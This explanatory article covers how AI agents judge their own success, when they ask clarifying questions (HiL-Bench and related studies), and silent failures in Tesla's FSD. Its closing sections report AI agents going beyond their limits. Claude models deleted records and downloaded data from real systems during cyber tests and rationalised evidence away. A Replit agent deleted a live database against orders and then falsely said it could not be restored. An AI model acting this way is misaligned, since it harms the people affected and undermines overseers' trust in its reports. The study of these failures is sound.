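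GLM-5.2's figures look much better than those from February, partly because its success rate is higher. It solved 73% of the easier set at the first attempt, and an agent with that success rate can overestimate it by at most 27 points. GPT-5.2-Codex, with a success rate of 35%, could overestimate by up to 65. Overconfidence therefore tends to shrink as a model solves more tasks, even if it gets no better at predicting which ones it will fail.

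On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Their identical estimates suggest that both models were judging how the task looked rather than what they could do. Qwen3.5-9B forecast its performance on another task reasonably well, predicting an 18% chance of success and succeeding in one of 32 attempts. But when Suvarna and colleagues later showed it the finished attempts, it scored 31 of the 32 as successes.

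### When agents can tell that they have failed

Agents judge their finished work much better on web research than on code. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on questions that take many searches to answer, and asked for a confidence score at every step. In the August 2026 results, the final score had a mean AUROC of 0.85. By the bell-curve model, a rule with that AUROC would catch 73 of every 100 failures, compared with 25 to 29 for Claude's and GPT's ordinary reviews of finished code.

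This is probably because an agent can check its answer to a search question. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Once the agent has a name, it can look up each clue, and if it never finds a name that fits, it has good reason to doubt its answer. But a patch can satisfy everything in the task description that the reviewer thinks to check and still fail a test the reviewer never sees. The scores fit this explanation, averaging about 0.89 on BrowseComp, a set of hard-to-find facts, and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on expert reasoning and less on looking things up.

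The signals that Li and colleagues tried scored well only late in an attempt. Halfway through, none had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help. The agents switched lines of search an average of 8.5 times per BrowseComp attempt, so their confidence at the halfway point was often about a line they would soon drop. In the headmaster search, the agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four steps, and on the fifth it opened a page about the right man. A rule that called for human help when confidence fell below 60% would have interrupted the agent just before it succeeded.

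Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. In their experiments, this worked better than stepping in midway. A failed web search wastes only some computing, but an agent that deletes records or sends messages as it goes may have done damage by the time its confidence becomes informative.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

An agent that attempts a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also get a high AUROC just by recognising the hard ones, even if it can't tell whether a given attempt has gone wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separated the two abilities by having small Qwen2.5 agents attempt the same tasks several times in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. For one of these agents, the AUROC of its self-assessments was 0.88 across different tasks but 0.65 across attempts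 at the same task. A baseline that used only the number of steps so far did better on the same-task comparison, scoring 0.75.

Before the agent took any action, its same-task score was 0.53, about the same as guessing. This is expected, because the agent starts every attempt with the same information and nothing has yet gone wrong.

Which ability matters depends on the decision. A manager dividing a week's tasks between an agent and a colleague needs to know which ones are hard for the agent. A user with a result from an agent that usually succeeds at that kind of task needs to know whether this run failed, and an estimate made beforehand can't help with that. Li and colleagues' 0.85 probably reflects some of each ability, since they ran every question eight times and pooled the attempts.

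### Failures on tasks that look easy

Bad runs are the main problem when a task looks trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept a question as a starting point only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong in four tries, and then wrote close variants of it.

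On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer every variant of a question correctly on every try. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Given several tries, all five models could solve at least one variant in every group, so they lacked consistency more than ability.

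Kelly and colleagues measured reliability, not confidence, but their results show why good calibration would help little here. A model that got 97% of the exam questions right and gave itself a 97% chance on each would be well calibrated, but it would never ask for help, even if it were set to ask whenever its confidence fell below 95%. If a shop used it to read 10,000 photographs of its shelves, and it was as reliable on those as on the exam, about 300 readings would be wrong, and the model would report the same confidence in them as in the rest.

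Thinking for longer does not help much either. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with questions about text or symbols. If a model sees a green letter as yellow, its reasoning starts from that mistake, as it did for the car that took a seam in the tarmac for a lane marking.

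## Do agents ask when a task lacks information they need?

An agent can have all the skill a task requires and still get it wrong because it lacks a fact that only the user knows. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that is building a daily sales report but doesn't know which time zone defines a business day. The agent could produce a well-formed report using any time zone, but the wrong one would put some sales on the wrong day.

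In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues showed that leading agents failed most tasks that lacked information they needed, even when they could ask a person. The best agents now do far better on the same test, but it is less clear whether they ask well in ordinary work, where nobody has counted the gaps in advance.

### Facts that only the user has

An estimate of success doesn't distinguish a hard task from an unclear one. An agent might give itself a 50% chance because a bug is hard to find, in which case its user may not be able to find it either. It might also give itself 50% because the request has two possible meanings, and the user can clarify which one they meant in a one-line reply.

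*JarvisBench* (2026), a test of assistants that work between people and their agents, includes a task only if it lacks a decision that belongs to the user, such as a preference, an authorisation or a judgement about whether a draft is acceptable. A task doesn't qualify just because it is difficult or lacks a fact that the agent could look up. The decision must also be one that becomes concrete only after the agent has inspected the files or produced something.

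At first, the agent may not know whether a fact is in the files or only in the user's head. It can search, and each failed search makes it more likely that the fact isn't there. Suppose a purchasing agent needs to know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. With invented numbers, there is a 50% chance that earlier orders record it, and a search finds it 80% of the time if they do. The first search therefore has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the chance for a second search is:

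(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 13%

A third search would have a 3% chance of succeeding. The agent should probably search once or twice and then ask, depending on how much the manager's time is worth.

### 300 tasks with 1,131 gaps

Trinh and colleagues built their test, HiL-Bench, from 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually complete. In each task, annotators hid, contradicted or made ambiguous three to five pieces of information. Of the 1,131 resulting gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One database question is about "overcrowded" schools, with no definition of overcrowding. In another, the agent must find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

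Annotators could not use a gap that an experienced programmer would fill correctly by habit, for example by retrying a failed connection three times. They also had to make sure the answer wasn't anywhere in the files.

Many of the gaps appear only once the agent has started work. A request to filter by "overall" rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would miss most of the gaps.

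The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions through a tool called ask_human. The colleague was another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which gave the answer if a question targeted one of the gaps and otherwise returned "irrelevant question". Each question could fill only one gap, and the model rejected broad questions, so agents couldn't get everything by asking whether anything was unclear. A real colleague might have guessed what a vague question was about, which makes the test stricter than asking for help in most offices.

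### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores questions with two percentages. Recall is the share of a task's gaps that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap. Ask-F1 combines them in a way that stays low unless both are reasonably high:

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4 out of 50, or 8%:

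(2 × 0.08 × 0.80) ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%

An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which would make this agent look fairly good. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

### What the agents asked, and what they missed

Trinh and colleagues ran each agent on the tasks with all the missing information supplied, and again with only the ask_human tool to get it. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

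| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
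| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates understate how well the better agents asked for missing information, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Claude noticed most of the gaps but still failed most of the tasks. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in 0.61⁴, or 14%, of its attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on the database tasks.

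Recall was much lower for Claude and Gemini on the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents know so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a familiar one without recognising that information is missing. A company's private definition of an "overcrowded" school has no familiar substitute, so agents can more easily notice when it is missing.

### Different models, different mistakes

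The researchers also used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by type of error, and found that each family of models tended to fail in a different way.

The GPT models rarely detected missing information. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task was missing about four pieces of information. More than half of the questions it did ask were useful. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation it had stated that the column did not exist in the production database.

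Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task and found 59% of the gaps, but almost two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant, often because they were too broad.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this in 45% of the database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, but there were only 20 such attempts, and Claude had no ask_human tool in any of them. When it had the tool, it still submitted despite evidence of failure in 8 of 20 such attempts. Those eight are better evidence of a problem, because Claude could have asked.

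Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HiL-Bench*, a summary for Scale AI's website, that the models need different training: one to detect uncertainty, another to act on it, and another to ask precise questions. A rule such as "ask more often" might help GPT-5.3-Codex but would probably make Gemini more annoying.

### A test that agents can't pass without asking

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if agents without the ask_human tool passed it no more than 5% of the time, which explains part of the fall in pass rates. An agent that never asks will score close to zero on these tasks, even if it would guess well in ordinary work, where the most natural reading of a request is often right. The pass rates are therefore poor evidence of how often coding agents hand in wrong work.

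The recall figures are more reliable. The researchers also required at least one model to pass nearly 90% of the time when given the missing information, so lack of skill can't explain most of the failures. The instructions told agents to ask a knowledgeable colleague when the files couldn't resolve something, but GPT-5.3-Codex still missed 86% of the gaps in the database tasks.

A more serious weakness is that every task is missing information. An agent could do well by assuming that something is always missing, even though that assumption would be wrong on clear tasks. Precision penalises unnecessary questions, but only on tasks where some questions were necessary.

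*Ambig-DS* (2026) tests data-science agents on both clear and ambiguous tasks. When the prompt encouraged questions, the agents asked often on both kinds of task. Their unnecessary questions were mostly about style, things the prompt had already stated, or matters outside the task. A more cautious prompt sharply reduced these questions, but it also suppressed many necessary ones, and the agents often chose an interpretation without telling anyone. Changing the prompt changed how often the agents asked but did little to improve their choice of when to ask.

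*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each blocked task with the workable task it came from, so an agent that always proceeds or always stops will fail one task in each pair.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Each useful question earned 0.3 points, while an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end of a task, the model earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

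They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and set aside 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind of task | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind | Passed before training | Passed after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | About 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
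| Coding | 4% | About 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The model's questions improved considerably in both precision and recall. The pass rates are less certain, because a 13-point rise on 30 test tasks is about four more passes.

The improvement also carried over from database tasks to coding tasks and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. But both sets use the same tool and have three to five gaps per task, so the model may partly have learned that tasks in this format always have something missing. Testing it on tasks with nothing missing would help separate the two explanations.

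The reward also encourages the model to ask on fairly weak suspicions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points for the question and 0.25 for the gap, or 0.55 in total, while a useless question costs 0.1. If *p* is the chance that a question finds a new gap, asking pays when:

0.55 × *p* > 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

That is true whenever *p* is above about 15%. This suits a test where every task has several gaps, but a developer who wants an agent for mostly clear tasks might need a larger penalty for useless questions.

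### Newer models

By 5 December 2026, the public ranking for Trinh and colleagues' test showed much higher scores. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These appear to be pass rates over three attempts for both kinds of task combined. The margins of error are about four points, so the top three are effectively tied. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%, while GPT-5.3-Codex remained at 4.3%.

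Changes in how Scale runs the test may account for part of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, compared with 24% in the paper. But the two leaders still pass about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6 does now. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers have also had many examples to learn from.

Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7%.

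Results are weaker on *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personas. Some users leave requirements out of their requests, mostly on tasks that involve finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

The models may have been right not to ask in some cases, since not every request had something missing. Their choice of questions is harder to defend, since 53% of the 609 questions across all models were about a requirement the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. The other 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted.

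### When an answer comes too late

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking which quarters the user meant before starting the table would have prevented the wasted work.

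To measure this effect, the researchers took 84 versions of tasks with information missing and supplied that information at set points in the work. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the results didn't depend on whether they noticed it was missing. The table shows pass rates over three attempts on fairly short tasks that used software tools. "Goal" means what the user wants the agent to produce, and "input" means which data it should use.

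| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the input keeps its value until about halfway through a task, but their figures seem to show it losing much of its value sooner. Supplying it 30% of the way through raised the pass rate from 33% to only 36%, an eighth of the gain from having it at the start. Information about the goal still provided a quarter of its starting gain at that point. The groups were small, with at most 28 combinations of model and task, so differences of a few points could be chance.

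Late answers were more useful for code repairs. When the missing information was a rule the repair had to follow, supplying it 90% of the way through raised the pass rate from 56% to 68%.

These results pose a problem for agents, because many of the information gaps in HiL-Bench appear only during the work. An agent could address this by exploring before it builds anything. For example, it could open the database, find the seven rating columns and ask which one to use before it writes the query.

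The agents in the study didn't usually ask that early. Across 300 further sessions in which they could ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Counting questions in ordinary use

In Anthropic's study of real Claude Code users, Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more often as tasks became more complex. Most of its stops were for things a user would normally have to provide, such as a choice between approaches or a password.

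Anthropic takes the increase in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures.

Usage records also can't show how many questions Claude should have asked but didn't. Suppose an agent does 100 simple tasks, of which 5 lack needed information, and asks about the gap in 4 of them. It then does 100 complex tasks, of which 30 have a gap, and asks about 9. The records would show more than twice as many questions on the complex tasks, much like Anthropic's data, but not that the number of missed gaps had risen from 1 to 21. HiL-Bench can count missed gaps only because annotators put the gaps into its tasks.

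What users said when they interrupted Claude is the closest thing to a record of questions it failed to ask. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting Claude. Claude probably should have asked for some of that context. However, users can only interrupt if they notice the problem while Claude is working, which is harder when they are away.

Experienced Claude Code users let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still supervising it but relying more on spotting trouble themselves.

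### The cost of asking too much

An agent could catch every gap by asking about everything, but this would take up its user's time and attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this burden for eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with a language model playing the customer. Each question adds 1 unit of burden for the interruption, up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable. Asking customers to confirm the only order they have placed is avoidable, but asking whether they will accept a particular replacement is not, because only they can decide.

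A language model scored the questions. To check the measure, the researchers had people compare pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions and judge which took more effort. Their judgments matched the measure in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task-completion score, so many of the questions were evidently worth little. But an agent that reached its limit had to continue without an answer, so limits also force some guesses. An online shop might accept slightly worse results in return for far fewer questions, but an accountant whose agent is correcting payroll records probably wouldn't.

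Agents can also reduce the cost by asking better questions. When they checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the cost fell by another 13%, with little loss in the task score. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of cost from their questions as any other model. How often a model asked questions did not predict how much it gained from them.

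Agents can also adjust to how busy the user is. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints when its prompt described a supervisor sitting beside it, waiting to answer questions. It completed 56% when the prompt described an executive and told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. It gained more per question with the executive, but less overall.

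A needless question does more harm when several agents share one person, as it does when Waymo's cars share remote assistants. If the sales-report agent asks about a time zone that is already in the company's records, another agent may have to wait for an answer that only the person can give. Wang, Liu and Wang suggest letting an agent keep working and searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In simulated cases, their method for coordinating agents, which includes this option, had total costs that were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask.

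People don't always mind being asked clarifying questions. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered them felt better understood and more satisfied than those who didn't, and reported less need to double-check the result. But they didn't trust the assistant significantly more or find its responses significantly more useful. Feeling less need to double-check could be a problem if the agent asked some sensible questions but missed another it should have asked.

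## What happens when a system fails and warns nobody?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes by itself, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when it goes wrong. FSD relies only on cameras to detect its surroundings. Because low sun, fog or dust can obscure a camera's view, the cars also run software that should detect poor visibility and alert the driver. If that software misses the problem, the car keeps driving with impaired visibility and the driver gets no warning.

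The US regulator NHTSA is concerned that this has happened repeatedly. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened the current stage of its investigation on 18 March. The document covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's cars used radar as well as cameras until the company began to drop radar in mid-2021. It developed its visibility detector as part of that change. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies during the investigation revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare that hides a vehicle from the cameras may also hide the evidence that the cameras are failing,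 much as worn lane markings can cause errors in both a driving system and its monitor.

Even when the detector works, the driver may miss the alert. A 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a purely visual alert is effectively silent when the icon is outside the driver's view. A driver watching the road, as Tesla requires, may well not be looking at the screen.

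NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change. It has also asked what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility, which can make a car brake for no reason, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Drivers would welcome fewer needless alerts, but they may also lose some useful ones, as with Waymo's questions to its assistants, and few would notice the loss.

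Tesla began developing another fix on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla estimated that this update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but didn't say it would have prevented them. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

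The drivers still had a duty to watch the road, but the July letter suggests that they may not have known that FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they had to intervene. It lists public statements that could have encouraged this misunderstanding. Tesla posted that FSD could drive "in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it could operate in all conditions. A driver who believes these posts has no reason to take extra care on seeing fog ahead.

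Nine crashes are not enough to estimate how often the detector fails. NHTSA believes the crash count may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented Tesla from identifying every crash with FSD switched on. The regulator is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. It has asked for monthly mileage, which would help it work out a crash rate. It has also asked how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay switched on, and how much time passes between detection and the alert, and between the alert and FSD switching off.

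Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By 5 December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. The current stage, an engineering analysis, typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

### How drivers respond without a warning

An experiment on a German test track shows how much a warning matters. DEKRA, a vehicle-inspection company, ran it with the Technical University of Dresden and describes it in *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024). The 49 participants had never used a highly automated car. They believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver behind a partition was steering from the passenger seat with a joystick. While riding, they read books or worked on their email, as a Level 3 system would allow.

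After several uneventful laps, each participant received a takeover request. For some, the display showed a sensor malfunction as the reason. For others, the request was a false alarm with no apparent cause. Participants had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, though four didn't try to take over at all.

A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning. Nobody took control in time. Six people took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the other lane, and 40 either took over much too late or did nothing. DEKRA doesn't account for the other three. The drift had little effect on heart rates, because most participants didn't recognise it as dangerous.

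The two results measure different things, since a person can have both hands on the wheel without being in safe control of the car. But the silent failure came after a takeover request, which should have made the failure easier to notice. In the ten minutes after a request, participants spent about 44% of the time watching the road and the car's controls, compared with 35% before it, whether or not the request had a clear cause. So they missed the car's drift even though they were already paying more attention than usual when it began.

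UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* also found that warnings made driving safer. It tested 72 people in a simulated Level 3 car, varying the traffic and whether warnings were available. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites an experiment in which 75% of participants failed to keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning.

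Drivers do much better when they are watching and the failure is obvious. Mole and colleagues note that drivers in earlier laboratory studies responded to such failures in about one to two seconds. Their own simulator experiment tested failures of different severity. A car drove itself into a bend, and its steering then went wrong by a fixed amount, as might happen if it began following another mark in the road instead of the lane edge. Participants took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

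The researchers measured severity as the time the car would take to leave its lane if the driver did nothing. The driver's safety margin is then:

time left at takeover = time to leave the lane − reaction time

In one condition, the car would have left its lane after 4.7 seconds. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have had 3.2 seconds left to correct the steering, but one who needed 5.1 seconds, the average after a request on the DEKRA track, would have reacted after the car had left the lane.

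A milder failure gives the driver more time, but Mole and colleagues found that drivers also reacted to it more slowly and less consistently. A slow drift can look like ordinary steering at first. The researchers used their results to model how drivers would respond to plausible failures on the road, and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. Real drivers may do worse, because every trial contained a steering error and the participants' main task was to watch for it.

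Supervising drivers may also have their hands off the wheel. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the system reached its limit in a bend and none of the 32 participants controlled the car safely. The study traced part of the drivers' delay to "hands-on time", the time needed to put their hands back on the wheel.

### When the warning comes too late

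A late warning can be almost as bad as none. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations where their lane-keeping failed. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Drivers typically need about 2.7 seconds to take control. Both cars would record a request, but a driver who waited for it would take over about two seconds after leaving the lane.

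Poor visibility makes late warnings more dangerous. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of 30 people, found that drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react to a takeover, and that how far they could see made no significant difference to this time. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 87 metres in 3.12 seconds. If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, a driver who starts to react when a stopped lorry appears will hit it before touching the brake. The alert therefore has to come when the car enters the fog, before any obstacle is visible.

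Even without a better alert, a car can help its driver notice problems that it has missed. Liu and He (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays projected onto the driver's view of the road to help drivers anticipate what is coming. Their simulator study of 48 people suggests that such displays improve responses to silent failures by making drivers more aware of the situation. The display can help without detecting the failure. For example, if it marks the vehicles the car has detected, a driver who is looking can notice that a lorry is unmarked and realise that the car has missed it.

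Researchers have studied takeover requests much more than silent failures. TU Dresden (2022) reported that fewer than 10% of published papers dealt with system failures caused by an error. Safety figures for handovers therefore come mostly from cases where the warning worked.

### Three kinds of silent failure in agents

An agent can fail silently by filling a gap with an assumption, by working around an obstacle without telling anyone, or by reporting success when it has failed. It can do all three in a single task.

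Filling a gap is the most ordinary of these, as when an agent picks its own cut-off for "quick" pit stops in HiL-Bench. The assumption may be right, but it becomes a silent failure when it is wrong and the finished work doesn't show that the agent made it.

A much more serious case occurred during a cybersecurity test of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic described it in September 2026, in an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real companies' systems. The test involved a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the test. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it had the same name and was reachable. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.

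The model almost never questioned this assumption. Anthropic later reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. So it could use information about authorisation when it had some, but it didn't treat missing information as a reason to stop. Nobody replied to the model during the test, so a question might have gone unanswered, but the model could have declined to continue.

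An agent works around an obstacle when it can't do a task in the permitted way and finds another. For example, a coding agent that lacks permission to open a customer file might use an old backup instead. Its report could look complete, and even be correct, but the person who set the permission might never learn that the agent bypassed it.

To measure this tendency, Anthropic built a test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. The right response was to stop and report that the task was impossible. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what it infers from the 30% figure about real systems.

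An agent can falsely report success because of an honest mistake in checking its work. In Suvarna and colleagues' test, for example, Qwen3.5-9B approved nearly all of its own failed attempts. An agent that checks its work this badly will tell its user that a failed job is done.

The best-known case of false reporting involved a coding agent sold by the company Replit. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. By Lemkin's account, the agent had also produced fake data and false test results earlier in the project.

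Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. That would protect live data whatever the agent reported, but it wouldn't make the agent's reports more reliable. Lemkin could hardly have overlooked a missing database, but the agent's false claim that it couldn't be restored was easier to believe. If he had believed it, an error that took one action to reverse could have become a permanent loss.

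### Models that discounted the evidence

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. The models could see signs of the error and responded in different ways.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real, and then caused harm outside the test. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence it gathered indicated that the internet was real, but the model concluded that it was using a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the test from intermediate points, the model usually continued.

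Anthropic's first explanation, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), was roughly that the models believed what they had been told. In September it withdrew that claim, at least in its strong form, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

Two experiments changed the company's view of Mythos 5. In one, researchers showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the steps that led to them. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during a task that it could finish only if the systems were legitimate targets.

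In the other experiment, the researchers returned to points in the original record, added clearer evidence that the system was real, and let the model continue. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a false belief had been driving its behaviour, evidence against that belief should have made more difference.

Anthropic calls these two problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms before. For example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

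Biased reasoning is a harder problem for escalation than overconfidence. An overconfident agent might improve if given better information about its chances, but Mythos 5 had better information and explained it away. A rule such as "stop if you have reason to think this system is real" would have depended on the same biased reasoning, so the model could have followed the rule and carried on.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. Their reasoning and actions were in the records, and some models tried to stop. According to Anthropic's preliminary account of the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it could not abort its task. An agent that decides to stop can do so only if the software around it provides a way.

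Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. The tests also ran without the safeguards in its released products. The incidents are good evidence that a capable coding agent can ignore warning signs for hours, though they are a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday use.

### How failures come to light

A driver who looks up from an email can see that the car is in the wrong lane even if the software has not detected the error. Drivers often look up too late to prevent a crash, as the DEKRA experiment shows, but a crash leaves noticeable damage and a place to look for a cause.

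A user who was doing something else while an agent worked sees mostly what the agent chose to put in its report. A sales total that uses the wrong time zone is still plausible and correctly formatted. To find the error, the user has to check the original records or notice a conflict with another figure. Errors are also harder to notice when the agent writes well.

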